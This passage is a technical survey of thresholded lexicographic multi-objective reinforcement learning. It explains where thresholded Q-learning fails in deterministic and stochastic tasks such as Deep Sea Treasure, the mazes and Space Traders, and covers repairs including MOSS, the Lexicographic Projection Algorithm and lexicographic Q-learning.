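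According to Tercan's summary, Vamplew and colleagues compared TLQ with weighted sums on three gridworlds whose fronts had different shapes, and TLQ did much better where the front was concave or most of the solutions lay on concave parts. In Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine collects nothing until the end, so the value still to come is always the total for the whole episode, and checking it against the threshold is valid at every step.

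This advantage over weighted sums depends on wanting a deterministic policy. A submarine that goes for the furthest treasure 40% of the time and the nearest one otherwise collects 50.2 in 8.2 steps on average, whereas reaching the middle treasure takes 14 steps. If only expected values matter, TLO ranks this mixture higher. Tercan restricts TLQ to deterministic policies on the grounds that one of them is always optimal, which is true for a single objective but not for TLO on expected values.

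### When costs build up along the way

TLQ fails when the thresholded objective gives rewards or penalties before the end of the task, because the agent compares the threshold only with the rewards and penalties still to come. In the 2011 experiments, weighted sums did better on such tasks.

Suppose a driver has $5 for tolls and wants to reach the most enjoyable destination within that budget. The first road costs $4, and after that the driver can pay $3 to reach a seaside town with an enjoyment score of 10, or $1 to reach a market town with a score of 6. At the start, the cheapest trip costs $5, so the first road looks acceptable. At the second choice, the remaining costs are $3 and $1, both within the threshold of $5. The driver picks the seaside town and spends $7 in total.

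Rewards already collected can cause the opposite error. Suppose a robot's target is 10 samples and it already has 8. It can collect 2 more safely or 6 more at some risk. The robot compares only the additional samples with the threshold of 10. Neither option reaches it, so the robot takes the risk to collect 6, although 2 would have been enough.

### When the reward comes only at the goal

TLQ can also fail when the first objective gives its only reward at the end, as in Deep Sea Treasure. Tercan and Prabhu show this with a three-by-three maze. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is in the middle of the top row. In the middle row, the left and middle tiles carry a penalty of 5 and the right tile has none. The direct route takes two moves and crosses a penalty tile, while the detour to the right takes four moves and avoids the penalty tiles.

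The first objective is to reach the goal, and the second is to avoid penalties. The reward at the goal is 10, and γ is 0.9. With capped values, the move into the goal has a value of τ₁. The move before it has a value of 0.9τ₁, which is below the threshold, and earlier moves have even lower values. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the update caps the value before discounting it. Away from the goal, the agent therefore takes the fastest route, which crosses the penalty tile.

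Storing uncapped values creates a different problem. At the start, the detour is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so the threshold must be 7.29 or lower to allow it. When the agent reaches the top right corner, moving left into the goal is worth 10. Moving right bumps it into the wall but is worth 9, because the calculation assumes that the agent will move left next. Both actions meet the threshold and neither incurs a penalty, so the agent has no reason to enter the goal. A threshold above 9 would rule out bumping into the wall, but it would also rule out the detour.

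Without discounting, every action is worth 10, because the agent can still reach the goal afterwards. Every action therefore looks satisfactory, and again the agent may never reach the goal.

Slack fails too, for a reason similar to the one in the earlier example of waiting next to a goal. The slack must be at least 9 − 7.29 = 1.71 to allow the detour, but less than 10 − 9 = 1 to rule out the bump. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below about 0.62. Slack also fails if the first objective is rewritten as a penalty of 1 per move, because the detour adds two moves and a bump adds only one, so any slack that allows the detour also allows the bump.

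Deep Sea Treasure avoids this problem because its second objective is to finish quickly. Tercan and Prabhu classify tasks by this property and by when the rewards arrive. A terminating objective gives a lower total to an episode that never finishes than to one that does. An endpoint objective gives rewards only in terminal states, while a path objective gives some earlier. The table classifies their examples.

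| Type of task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint objective first, terminating objective last | Deep Sea Treasure | TLQ worked |
| Non-terminating endpoint objective first | Urban driving, with slack | TLQ worked |
| Path objective first | 2011 gridworld experiments | TLQ failed |
| Terminating endpoint objective first, non-terminating objective last | Three-row maze | TLQ failed |

TLQ has succeeded on individual tasks but can fail on others of the same type. Tercan and Prabhu tested it on a task in which the agent descends a binary tree with five levels of choices to find a fruit with the right amounts of six nutrients. Like Deep Sea Treasure, this task has endpoint objectives and a terminating last objective, but TLQ did not find the desired fruit. They suggest the larger number of objectives may be the reason.

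A larger maze shows that TLQ can reach the goal but still choose a bad route. This maze has 11 rows, two with heavy penalties of 5 and two with light penalties of 4. The direct route takes 10 moves and crosses all four penalty rows. A route along the right-hand column takes 12 moves and crosses only the two light penalties, while a route that avoids all penalties takes 16 moves.

A designer who accepts 12 moves can set the threshold to the discounted value of arriving after 12 moves, and TLO on whole policies then selects the route along the right-hand column. But as the agent approaches the goal, the remaining values rise further above the threshold, so it can make more detours. TLQ with uncapped values therefore allows the agent to avoid the light penalties as well, and the agent either reaches the goal in 16 moves or never reaches it.

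Slack has the reverse problem, because a slack that allows a detour late in the route also allows the same detour earlier. Two extra moves lose 1.71 when the direct route to the goal is two moves long, but less when the agent is further away.

### Why the Bellman equation does not hold

The Bellman equation assumes that the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there, but under TLO it can. At the second toll choice, a driver who has spent nothing should go to the seaside, while one who has spent $4 should go to the market town. Both drivers are at the same location, so a table with one entry per location and action cannot give the right choice for both.

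The equation also assumes that the agent will later take the actions used in the calculation but, as with LVI, it may not. In the three-row maze, the agent may bump into the wall again at its next step, because any action whose value is above the threshold is acceptable.

Tercan and Prabhu tried to correct this by valuing the next state by the action the agent would select there under the thresholds, but the values then oscillate. Suppose the threshold is 7 and the agent in the top right corner currently moves left. Bumping is worth 9, which meets the threshold. If the agent switches to bumping, the next updates lower its value to 8.1, 7.29 and then 6.56, which is below the threshold. The agent goes back to moving left, the value of bumping returns to 9, and the cycle repeats. A margin around the threshold can stop the policy from switching, but the final policy then depends on the initial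 values.

They had a similar problem with a version based on SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes. SARSA's convergence proof requires the agent to end up choosing the action with the highest value, but TLQ sometimes chooses another by design. The policy kept oscillating in their experiments.

Another attempt also gave the last objective a tolerance, then used the first objective again to choose among the remaining actions. In the corner of the maze, moving left and bumping have the same penalty, so the agent would move left. This addresses the unnecessary delay, but the results were highly sensitive to both tolerances, and the problem in the larger maze remained.

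### Adding the accumulated reward to the state

In a deterministic task with one threshold, the agent can avoid these failures by keeping track of how much of the threshold remains. If it receives a reward r on the first objective, the threshold for the rest of the task becomes:

τ′ = (τ − r)/γ

The agent treats this remaining threshold as part of the state. An action is acceptable if the best continuation after it meets the remaining threshold. Since nothing is random, the agent can always carry out that continuation.

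The designer sets only the initial threshold, and the formula adjusts it at every step. In the toll example, γ is 1 and the initial threshold is −5. After the driver pays $4, the threshold becomes −5 + 4 = −1, so only the $1 road is acceptable. In the three-row maze, an initial threshold of 7.29 becomes 8.1, 9 and finally 10 as the agent takes the detour. In the top right corner, bumping into the wall is worth only 9, so the agent has to enter the goal.

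For undiscounted path objectives, Tercan and Prabhu combine the two objectives into one. Each state in their version of the toll problem consists of a city and the remaining budget c. The driver receives a reward only at the end of the trip. If c is at least zero, the reward is the destination's enjoyment score, which is always positive. If c is negative, the reward is λc, a penalty proportional to the overspend. For the driver with $1 left, the market town gives 6 and the seaside gives −2λ. Tercan and Prabhu prove that this reward ranks trips in the same order as the original objectives, so ordinary Q-learning applies with its usual guarantees.

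If the driver also enjoys the cities along the way, the agent can receive that reward as it arises. The designer then has to subtract a constant from the final reward of any trip over budget, and this constant must exceed the most enjoyment a trip could provide.

The main drawback is a larger state space. With 100 cities and a $5 budget tracked in 10-cent steps, there can be 5,100 combinations of city and remaining budget, not counting overspends. The single reward can also make learning harder. Until the agent learns to stay within the budget, every completed trip gives a negative reward while continuing to drive gives zero, so the agent may learn to avoid finishing.

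With several thresholds, the agent must track the amount remaining for each. Tercan and Prabhu's reward also requires the designer to know which thresholds the agent can meet together. They suggest finding this out by adding thresholds one at a time or by binary search, but a learning agent cannot easily tell whether a set of thresholds is impossible to meet or just takes a long time to learn to meet.

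The proof compares individual trips, which is enough when a deterministic policy always produces the same trip. With random transitions, a policy can meet the threshold on average and still miss it on some trips. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) examines further failures of TLQ.

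## Why thresholded Q-learning fails in stochastic environments

When rewards or transitions are random, the designer has to decide whether a threshold applies to the average over many episodes or to each episode. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ) has its most serious problems when the threshold applies to the average, because the right action in one state can then depend on what the agent would do in states it never visits in that episode.

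### Average returns and single episodes

Ding and colleagues credit the distinction between these two criteria to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* by Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues. Let G be the vector of total discounted rewards in one episode, and let f be a function that turns such a vector into a single score.

- **Scalarized expected return (SER)** is f(E[G]). It averages the returns over episodes and then scores the average.
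- **Expected scalarized return (ESR)** is E[f(G)]. It scores each episode's return and then averages the scores.

If f is a weighted sum, the two are equal. A threshold makes f nonlinear, so they can differ.

Suppose a driver wants to pay as little as possible while keeping the time within a threshold of 30 minutes. The main road is free and takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten, but accidents make it take 60 minutes on the tenth. The toll road costs $3 and always takes 28 minutes. The score is minus the toll if the time is within the threshold, and 100 lower if it isn't.

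For a commuter who cares about the average journey, SER is the right criterion. The main road takes 24 minutes on average, which is within the threshold, so it scores 0. The toll road scores −3, so the commuter takes the main road.

ESR is the right criterion for a traveller whose train leaves in 30 minutes. On the main road, the traveller misses the train one day in ten, so the average score is 0.1 × (−100) = −10. The toll road still scores −3, so the traveller pays the toll.

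ESR averages scores, but thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) only ranks vectors, so ESR needs a number such as the penalty of 100. If the penalty were below 30, the traveller would take the main road and accept the missed trains. SER needs no penalty because the designer can apply TLO directly to the average times and tolls.

### When only the rewards are random

*The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2021) first studies a task with random rewards but fixed transitions. The agent's first step earns either 1 or 3 on objective 1, with equal probability, and always leads to the same state. The agent then chooses among five actions, A to E. Action A earns 10 on objective 2 and action E earns 0, but E earns the most on objective 1. The threshold for objective 1 is 4.4.

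Under ESR, the agent should choose its action based on the reward it has actually received. After a reward of 1, only action E reaches the threshold. After a reward of 3, every action reaches it, so the agent takes A. This policy averages 4.6 on objective 1 and 5 on objective 2.

Under SER, the luck of a single episode shouldn't affect the choice. The first step earns 2 on average and action C adds 2.5, so always taking C gives an average of 4.5, which meets the threshold, and gives 6 on objective 2. To find this policy, the agent has to add the expected reward from its earlier steps, rather than the reward it actually received, to each action's value.

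Vamplew and colleagues ran each version 20 times. The ESR learner behaved as described, and the SER learner settled on C in 19 runs. In the other run, the first reward happened to average 1.891 during training, so C's estimated total was 4.391, just below the threshold. The learner therefore chose D, which is worth only 5 on objective 2.

### Two branches that share one threshold

Adding expected rewards no longer solves the problem when transitions are random. Suppose an agent enters one of two branches with equal probability. Each branch offers a safe action, which always succeeds but carries a penalty of 10, and a risky action, which succeeds with probability 0.85 and carries no penalty. The agent must succeed at least 90% of the time on average and, subject to that, should keep the penalty low.

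| Action in branch 1 | Action in branch 2 | Average success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 1.0 | 10 |
| safe | risky | 0.925 | 5 |
| risky | safe | 0.925 | 5 |
| risky | risky | 0.85 | 0 |

The best deterministic policy takes the safe action in one branch and the risky action in the other. TLQ rejects the risky action in both branches because its value of 0.85 is below the threshold of 0.9, and so incurs a penalty of 10 in every episode.

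Neither actual nor expected accumulated reward helps here, because the agent has earned nothing when it reaches either branch. Every value that the agent can compare is the same in both branches. Any deterministic rule that uses only these values must therefore choose the same action in both, but the best policy requires different actions.

The agent also has to commit to the policy in advance. If it reapplies the threshold when it reaches the branch where it planned to take the risk, 0.85 is below the threshold, so the agent switches to the safe action.

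Local slack has the same weakness. A global slack of 0.1 below the best success rate permits any policy with an average success rate of at least 0.9, including the one with a cost of 5. But lexicographic value iteration with a local slack of 0.1 removes the risky action in both branches, because that action lowers the success rate by 0.15.

### How the threshold violates independence

The earlier example of a driver facing a possible diversion showed that TLO violates the independence axiom. In the two-branch task, this violation appears as a link between branches. The right action in branch 1 depends on the action the agent would take in branch 2:

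- If the agent would play safe in branch 2, the risky action is better in branch 1. Both actions then meet the threshold, with averages of 0.925 and 1.0, and the risky one is cheaper.
- If the agent would take the risk in branch 2, the safe action is better in branch 1. It gives an average of 0.925, while the risky action gives 0.85 and misses the threshold.

In an episode that goes to branch 1, the agent never sees branch 2. Branch 2 contributes equally to both actions, so under independence, their ranking must stay the same whatever happens in branch 2.

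The strict lexicographic order satisfies this requirement. With success ranked first, the safe action is better in branch 1 in both cases, because 1.0 is higher than 0.925 and 0.925 is higher than 0.85. More generally, suppose a branch occurs with probability p and two actions there have value vectors u and v. The values of the two resulting policies differ by p(u − v), because the contributions from all other branches cancel. The strict order depends only on the sign of the first nonzero component of this difference, and multiplying by p does not change that sign.

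If the other branches contribute c to the average, TLO compares min(pu₁ + c, τ) with min(pv₁ + c, τ) on the first objective. The cap τ prevents c from cancelling, so whether the two values tie depends on c. The failure therefore comes from the threshold, not from the priority order, and an agent with strict priorities can safely decide one state at a time.

Planning researchers had described the problem years earlier. In *Probabilistic Planning Is Multi-Objective* (2007), Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati gave an example with two branches that occur with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The planner chooses between two sub-plans in each branch and must succeed with probability 0.6 at the lowest cost. The best overall plan uses a low-cost sub-plan in the rare branch, even though that sub-plan's success probability is below 0.6, because the common branch makes up the shortfall. For instance, a sub-plan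 that succeeds 75% of the time in the common branch gives an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, even if the rare branch always fails.

Vamplew and colleagues say that researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning had largely overlooked this analysis. They call the plan that meets 0.6 in each branch the ESR solution, but strictly, this plan applies the threshold to the average within each branch, not to single episodes, which can only succeed or fail.

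### The Space Traders experiment

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley first reported the consequences for Q-learning in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their test task, Space Traders, has two decisions. A ship carries a shipment from its home planet A to planet B, then returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow but safe indirect path, a direct path where pirates may stop it, or an instant teleporter that fails more often. A failure on either leg ends the episode.

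| Leg | Path | Chance of success | Time if successful | Time if failed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | indirect | 1.0 | 12 | – | 12 |
| A to B | direct | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| A to B | teleporter | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | indirect | 1.0 | 10 | – | 10 |
| B to A | direct | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| B to A | teleporter | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first objective gives a reward of 1 for returning home and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of success. The second is to take as little time as possible. The threshold on success is 0.88, and there are nine deterministic policies:

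| Outward path | Return path | Success | Average time | Meets 0.88? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| indirect | indirect | 1.0 | 22 | yes |
| indirect | direct | 0.9 | 19.9 | yes |
| indirect | teleporter | 0.85 | 12 | no |
| direct | indirect | 0.9 | 14.5 | yes |
| direct | direct | 0.81 | 12.61 | no |
| direct | teleporter | 0.765 | 5.5 | no |
| teleporter | indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 | no |
| teleporter | direct | 0.765 | 6.715 | no |
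| teleporter | teleporter | 0.7225 | 0 | no |

The best policy under SER is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which takes 14.5 units of time. TLQ instead arrives at the reverse, an indirect flight out and a direct flight back:

1. At planet B, the agent has earned nothing on the success objective, whichever path it took. It compares the return paths' success rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.85 with 0.88 and rejects the teleporter. The direct path is faster than the indirect one, so the agent takes it.
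2. At planet A, the values now assume a direct return. Success is 0.9 for an indirect outward flight, 0.81 for a direct one and 0.765 for the teleporter. Only the indirect flight meets the threshold.

The resulting policy takes 19.9 units and succeeds no more often than the best policy. Both policies accept a 10% risk of failure, but on different legs. Flying directly saves 7.5 units on the outward leg, including 1 unit because failed trips have no return flight, but only 2.1 units on the return leg.

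The best policy succeeds with probability 0.9 from A and 1.0 from B, so it would still be better than TLQ's policy if the designer required the threshold to hold from every state instead of only from the start. TLQ misses it because the agent fixes its action for B before considering how much risk would be useful at A.

Vamplew and colleagues trained the SER version of TLQ, which adds expected accumulated rewards, in 20 runs of 20,000 episodes. Twelve runs ended with the indirect-direct policy, four with two indirect flights and two with an indirect flight followed by the teleporter, which does not meet the threshold. One run found the best policy, which they attribute to chance. (The reported counts add up to 19.)

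Randomization would do better than any of the nine policies. If the ship teleports out 65% of the time, takes the indirect route out otherwise, and always returns by the indirect route, it succeeds with probability 0.9025 and takes about 13.2 units of time. Teleporting out 80% of the time lowers the success probability to exactly 0.88 and the time to 11.2 units. Vamplew and colleagues note that such varied behaviour may be unsuitable in some applications.

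### Attempts to repair the algorithm

Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment and tried changes to the rewards, to the rule for choosing actions, and to what the agent chooses between. They ran each setting 20 times. They used both a constant learning rate and one that fell steadily to zero. The falling rate removes most of the noise from the final estimates. The table shows how many runs found the SER-optimal policy.

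| Method | Version of the task | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SER version of TLQ | original | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for failure | original | 10 | 20 |
| Penalty for failure | extra state | 0 | 0 |
| Statistics from all episodes | original | 15 | 20 |
| Statistics from all episodes | times swapped | 0 | 0 |
| Choice among whole policies | original | 14 | 20 |

With the falling rate, the unmodified algorithm ended with the indirect-direct policy in all 20 runs. The failure is therefore systematic, and better estimates make the failure more consistent.

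The first change penalizes a failed flight with a reward of −1 on the success objective. Total rewards now range from −1 to 1, so the threshold becomes 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76. A direct outward flight has an expected reward of −0.1. At planet B, the agent adds this to 0.8, the value of returning directly, and gets 0.7, which is below the threshold. The agent therefore returns indirectly, which is the correct choice.

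The change works because the penalty falls on the same step as the risky choice. To test this, Ding and colleagues added a state that delays the failure by one step after a direct outward flight. The expected reward on arrival at B is then zero again, and the agent reverts to the indirect-direct policy. A designer would have to know the structure of the task to place the penalties correctly, and in some tasks no suitable reward may exist.

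**Statistics from all episodes.** The second change, multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning (MOSS), estimates what each action would do to the average over all episodes, including those that never reach the current state. It scores action a in state s by:

U(a) = p(s)[P(s) + Q(s, a)] + (1 − p(s))E′

p(s) is the share of episodes that visit s, P(s) is the average reward earned before reaching s, and E′ is the average return in episodes that don't visit s. For example, a ship that always flies out directly reaches B in 90% of episodes and earns nothing on the success objective in the rest. Flying back directly then gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is too low, and flying back indirectly gives 0.9.

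MOSS failed when Ding and colleagues swapped the times of the two legs, a change that makes the indirect-direct policy the best. The agent should then reach B every time, but it sometimes explores riskier outward paths during training, and the statistics include those episodes. A direct return appears to meet the threshold only if 0.9p(s) is at least 0.88, so p(s) must be at least 0.978. Exploration kept p(s) below that. With the falling learning rate, all 20 runs ended with a direct outward flight and an indirect return. With the constant rate, 15 runs ended that way, and noise led the other five to policies that use the teleporter on one leg.

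In the honours thesis *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, Ding (2022) also tested a two-phase version that gathers its statistics only while following the current best policy. Ding and colleagues report that this did not solve the problem either.

**Choice among whole policies.** In the third change, the agent chooses one of the nine policies at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. It learns one value vector per policy, so it can apply TLO to whole policies and never has to choose an action at B in isolation. With a falling learning rate, this succeeded in all 20 runs on the original task, all 20 with the extra state, and 19 of 20 with the times swapped. However, the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so three actions and 20 states give about 3.5 billion policies.

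Ding and colleagues also discuss K-learning, an algorithm Vincent proposed in 2024. Its values depend on the entire path so far instead of only the current state, and it finds the SER-optimal policy for Vamplew and colleagues' tasks in most runs. But a table of paths needs memory that grows exponentially with the number of states.

Space Traders is a tiny task built as a counterexample, so these results do not show how often the problem occurs in practice. The problem arises only when SER, a nonlinear preference and random transitions are combined. Ding and colleagues suggest that it went unnoticed partly because the standard tests had little randomness. Three of the four tasks in a widely used 2011 set were deterministic, and the fourth had random events in only one state.

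### Noisy estimates near a threshold

Choosing among whole policies removes the problem of local decisions, but with a constant learning rate this method still failed in six of 20 runs because of noise in the estimated values.

In ordinary Q-learning, if an error of 0.5 in one action's estimated value makes the agent choose it over the best action, the agent loses at most 0.5. With a threshold, a small error can cause a much larger loss. Ding and colleagues give an example with two actions worth (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). Suppose the threshold on the first objective is 8.8 (they print 0.88, apparently a misprint) and the penalty for missing it is 100. Only the first action meets the threshold, so it is the better choice, with a score of 5. If noise raises the estimate of the second action's first value by 0.5 to 9, the agent chooses that action, expecting a score of 6, but gets −94.

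The values in Space Traders are close enough to the threshold for this to happen often. With a constant learning rate α, recent episodes always have the most influence on an estimate, so the estimate never settles. If the agent updates it after every episode and the outcomes have standard deviation σ, the estimate's own standard deviation is about:

σ√(α/(2 − α))

The best policy succeeds 90% of the time, so its σ is 0.3. With the α = 0.01 used in the experiments, the standard deviation of its estimate is about 0.021, while the threshold is only 0.02 below 0.9. As a rough guide, the estimate would therefore be below the threshold about a sixth of the time. A policy with a true success rate of 0.85 would appear to meet the threshold about an eighth of the time.

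If the agent's estimate for an action is too high, it keeps choosing the action, sees it fail, and corrects the estimate. If the estimate drops below the threshold, the agent stops choosing the action and gets little new evidence to correct it with. One run by Vamplew and colleagues shows both. At planet B, the agent briefly switched to the teleporter at around 8,500 and 9,500 episodes and then corrected itself. At around 13,500 episodes, the direct path's estimate fell below the threshold. The agent was exploring little by then, so the estimate never recovered, and the run ended with two indirect flights.

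Lucky streaks can also lead the agent to favor very poor choices. In one run where the agent chose among whole policies, the policy of taking two direct flights succeeded several times in a row, and the agent temporarily ranked it first even though its true success rate is 0.81.

A falling learning rate helps because later episodes move the estimates less. With a plain average over n episodes, the standard deviation is 0.3/√n, so after about 2,000 episodes the distance of 0.02 equals three standard deviations. Half the distance would require four times as many episodes. If a policy's true value is exactly at the threshold, as it is for the best randomized policy above, no amount of data reliably puts the estimate on the right side. Ding and colleagues expect larger problems with neural networks, which add their own errors.

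### When accumulated reward is enough

TLQ's defenders can reply that many designers want ESR, which scores each episode separately. What the agent would have done in another branch then doesn't affect the current episode's score, so a state that includes the reward accumulated so far contains all the history the agent needs.

The designer can reward the agent once, at the end of the episode, with the score f of its accumulated total. The result is an ordinary MDP, so the Bellman equation holds even with random transitions. The combined reward that Tercan and Prabhu use for trips with a toll budget has this form. With random transitions, Q-learning on that reward maximizes the average score, although some trips may still go over budget.

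However, the agent has to learn the average score, not the average vector. Suppose it needs one more sample to reach its target. One action collects exactly one sample, while another does better on a lower-priority objective but collects none or two with equal probability. Both average one sample, so an agent that stores vectors treats both as meeting the target and takes the second, which misses the target half the time. Ding and colleagues call this kind of problem value interference, a term from Vamplew and colleagues (2024). It did not arise in the task with random rewards because all the randomness came before the choice.

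ESR suits cases where a good result in one episode can't make up for a bad one in another. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment, where each patient cares about their own cure and side effects. SER suits cases where surpluses and shortfalls balance out, such as a factory that can store what it produces and needs to meet only an average daily output.

A target for the probability of success also calls for SER. A single episode scores 1 or 0 for success, so under ESR a threshold of 0.88 has the same effect as any other threshold between 0 and 1. If a failed trip scores M less than a successful one of the same length, the average score is:

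−(average time) − M × (probability of failure)

This is a weighted sum. In Space Traders, its optimal policy is two teleports if M is below about 67, a teleport out and an indirect return if M is between 67 and 90, and two indirect flights if M is above 90. The direct-indirect policy is not optimal for any M, although it is the fastest deterministic policy with a success rate of at least 0.88.

SER can still hide important differences between branches. In the two-branch example, the average of 0.925 combines a success rate of 1.0 in one branch with 0.85 in the other. If the branches were two groups of patients, one group would bear all the risk. A designer who finds this unacceptable should apply the threshold to each branch separately, and TLQ's choice of the safe action in both would then be correct.

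Vamplew and colleagues also suggest maximizing SER subject to a limit on how much results vary between episodes. Their example is a fishing company that needs a good average catch to maintain its cash flow. Very large catches are hard to store and very small ones disappoint customers, so the company might accept a lower average if its catches were steadier.

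## Learning algorithms that avoid or limit these failures

Choosing among whole policies worked in Space Traders but is practical only in tiny tasks. In larger tasks, an agent can evaluate a single policy from the start state and improve it gradually.

The two-branch task shows why this helps. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the agent takes the safe action in each branch. The average success rate is 0.85 + 0.075(p₁ + p₂) and the average cost is 5(p₁ + p₂). To succeed at least 90% of the time, the agent needs p₁ + p₂ to be at least 2/3, so the minimum average cost is about 3.3. Both averages depend only on the sum, so extra safety in one branch can make up for risk in the other. An agent that applies the threshold in each branch separately has an average cost of 10.

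### Adding thresholds in priority order

To apply thresholds exactly to a whole policy, the planner solves a series of constrained MDPs, adding thresholds in priority order until no policy can meet them all. Tercan and Prabhu observe that if one policy can meet every threshold, the priority order no longer matters and a single constrained MDP is enough. The planner's main task is therefore to find how many thresholds, starting from the highest priority, a single policy can meet.

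If objective k cannot reach its threshold, let Vₖ* be the best value it can reach while the higher-priority objectives meet their thresholds. Several policies may achieve this value. To choose among them, the planner can add the constraint Vₖ ≥ Vₖ* and continue with the next objective.

Suppose the driver with three routes wants an average time of at most 30 minutes, then a risk score of at most 0.5, then low fuel use. The driver can easily meet the time threshold, but the lowest possible risk within it is about 0.77, which requires taking the back road on 3 trips in 13 and the ring road on the rest. Since the risk threshold can't be met and only this mixture minimizes risk, fuel use does not affect the choice.

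Each step solves the same linear program as for global slack, with τᵢ in place of Vᵢ* − δᵢ. With 15 thresholds, the planner may need 15 tests. A binary search needs only four, because a policy that meets the first eight thresholds also meets the first seven.

### The Lexicographic Projection Algorithm

Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA) works through the thresholds in the same order but adjusts one policy throughout. The policy is a function with parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network that outputs action probabilities. Jᵢ(θ) is the policy's value for objective i from the start state, and its gradient is the direction of change in θ that raises Jᵢ fastest. LPA never computes optimal values for individual states, so it doesn't need the Bellman equation, which fails under thresholds.

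Each update has four steps:

1. Estimate the value and the gradient of every objective.
2. Find the first objective whose value is below its threshold. If there is none, choose the last objective.
3. Start with the gradient of that objective and go through the higher-priority objectives in order. Whenever the direction makes an angle of more than 90° − Δ with a higher objective's gradient, replace it with the nearest vector within that angle.
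4. Check the result against all the higher-priority gradients again. If it is within the permitted angle of each, change θ in that direction. Otherwise, stop.

The vectors within a given angle of a gradient form a cone, so step 3 projects the original vector onto a cone. If that vector has length ℓ and makes an angle φ with the higher objective's gradient, the projected vector has length ℓ sin(φ + Δ). With Δ = 2°, about 85% of the length remains when φ = 120° and 14% when φ = 170°. When φ + Δ reaches 180°, the projected vector is zero, and the agent cannot improve the lower objective without too much risk to the higher one.

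The angle Δ controls how strongly the update protects the higher objective. At Δ = 0, the agent may move at a right angle to that objective's gradient, which is harmless only for infinitely small steps. Suppose J₁ = −(x² + y²) and the current parameters are (1, 0), so J₁ is −1. A step of 0.2 at a right angle to the gradient leads to (1, 0.2), where J₁ is −1.04. With Δ = 10°, a step of the same length also moves slightly towards the peak, and J₁ rises to about −0.97. In this example, any step shorter than 2 sin Δ, or about 0.35, raises J₁.

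This caution usually pushes the higher objective further above its threshold, where further gains have no value. Tercan and Prabhu therefore offer an optional active-constraint rule, which ignores a higher objective while its value exceeds its threshold by more than a buffer b. They tested the rule on two simple functions, with a threshold of −0.5 on the first. Without the rule, the final values were −0.450 and −0.580. With the rule and a buffer of 0.01, they were −0.496 and −0.554. The rule improved the second function by using the first function's margin above its threshold, but the path zigzagged because the algorithm repeatedly lowered the first function too far and then corrected it.

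### What the convergence result assumes

Tercan and Prabhu prove that, with small enough steps, each update raises the current objective without lowering any objective that has already met its threshold. The updates continue until the current objective reaches its maximum or no direction is within the permitted angle of every relevant gradient. In the second case, the resulting policy may not be the best one under the thresholds.

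The proof assumes that every objective is concave in the parameters, so that it has no separate local peaks, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. For two objectives, a projected step keeps J₁ from falling if the step size α satisfies:

α ≤ 2 sin Δ ‖∇J₁‖ / (L sin(φ + Δ) ‖∇J₂‖)

At Δ = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so the proof allows no step. The permitted step also shrinks as J₁ approaches its maximum, where its gradient is small.

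Neither assumption generally holds for a neural network policy, whose value can have many local peaks. A learning agent also has to estimate the gradients from samples. The proof does not cover the active-constraint rule either, since that rule is designed to let higher-priority objectives fall towards their thresholds.

### Results on the mazes and the fruit tree

In their experiments, Tercan and Prabhu combined LPA with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. The policy was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. They trained it from ten random seeds on each of two mazes and counted a run as successful if the final policy succeeded in at least 90 of 100 episodes.

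In the first maze, limiting penalties from bad tiles took priority over minimizing time. These penalties build up along the way, which is a known cause of failure for thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ). Seven of the ten runs succeeded. In the second maze, reaching the goal took priority over avoiding bad tiles, as in the three-row maze where TLQ may never reach the goal. Only four of ten runs succeeded after 4,000 episodes.

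In a successful run on the second maze, the agent's rate of reaching the goal initially dropped while it learned to avoid penalties. Tercan and Prabhu suggest that the agent was trying policies that avoid penalties by staying in place. It later learned to reach the goal without penalties.

LPA can therefore solve tasks that TLQ cannot, but it does not do so reliably. A designer can test each policy and train again if it fails. If each run has a 40% chance of success, five independent runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one good policy. Repeated training is reasonable in a fast simulation, but much less so on a physical robot.

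Tercan and Prabhu compared LPA directly with TLQ on the task of finding the right fruit in a binary tree. In results averaged over three seeds, LPA found the desired fruit with a suitable Δ, while TLQ and projection with Δ = 0 failed. The result was sensitive to Δ, though they expect a more stable policy-gradient algorithm to help.

None of these tasks has random transitions, so the experiments do not test for the branch-by-branch error. The published algorithm would need a change to avoid this error, because after each episode it compares the threshold with that episode's total reward. To apply the threshold to the average instead, the agent would have to estimate each objective's value over many episodes before choosing which objective to improve.

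### A small tolerance for estimation errors

The two methods in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, avoid the branch-by-branch error differently, by targeting the strict order. Strict priorities satisfy independence, so an agent can decide one state at a time without making this error.

The first method is a form of Q-learning that deletes actions in nearly the same way as lexicographic value iteration (LVI), with a small tolerance η to allow for estimation errors. For example, if two equally good actions have estimated values of −29.98 and −30.03, a tolerance of 0.1 keeps both, so the second objective can decide between them. With no tolerance, the method is the same as an earlier algorithm by Gabor and colleagues.

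Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a policy that is optimal under the strict order if:

- the sets of states and actions are finite and the rewards are bounded
- every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode
- the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rates fall at a suitable speed
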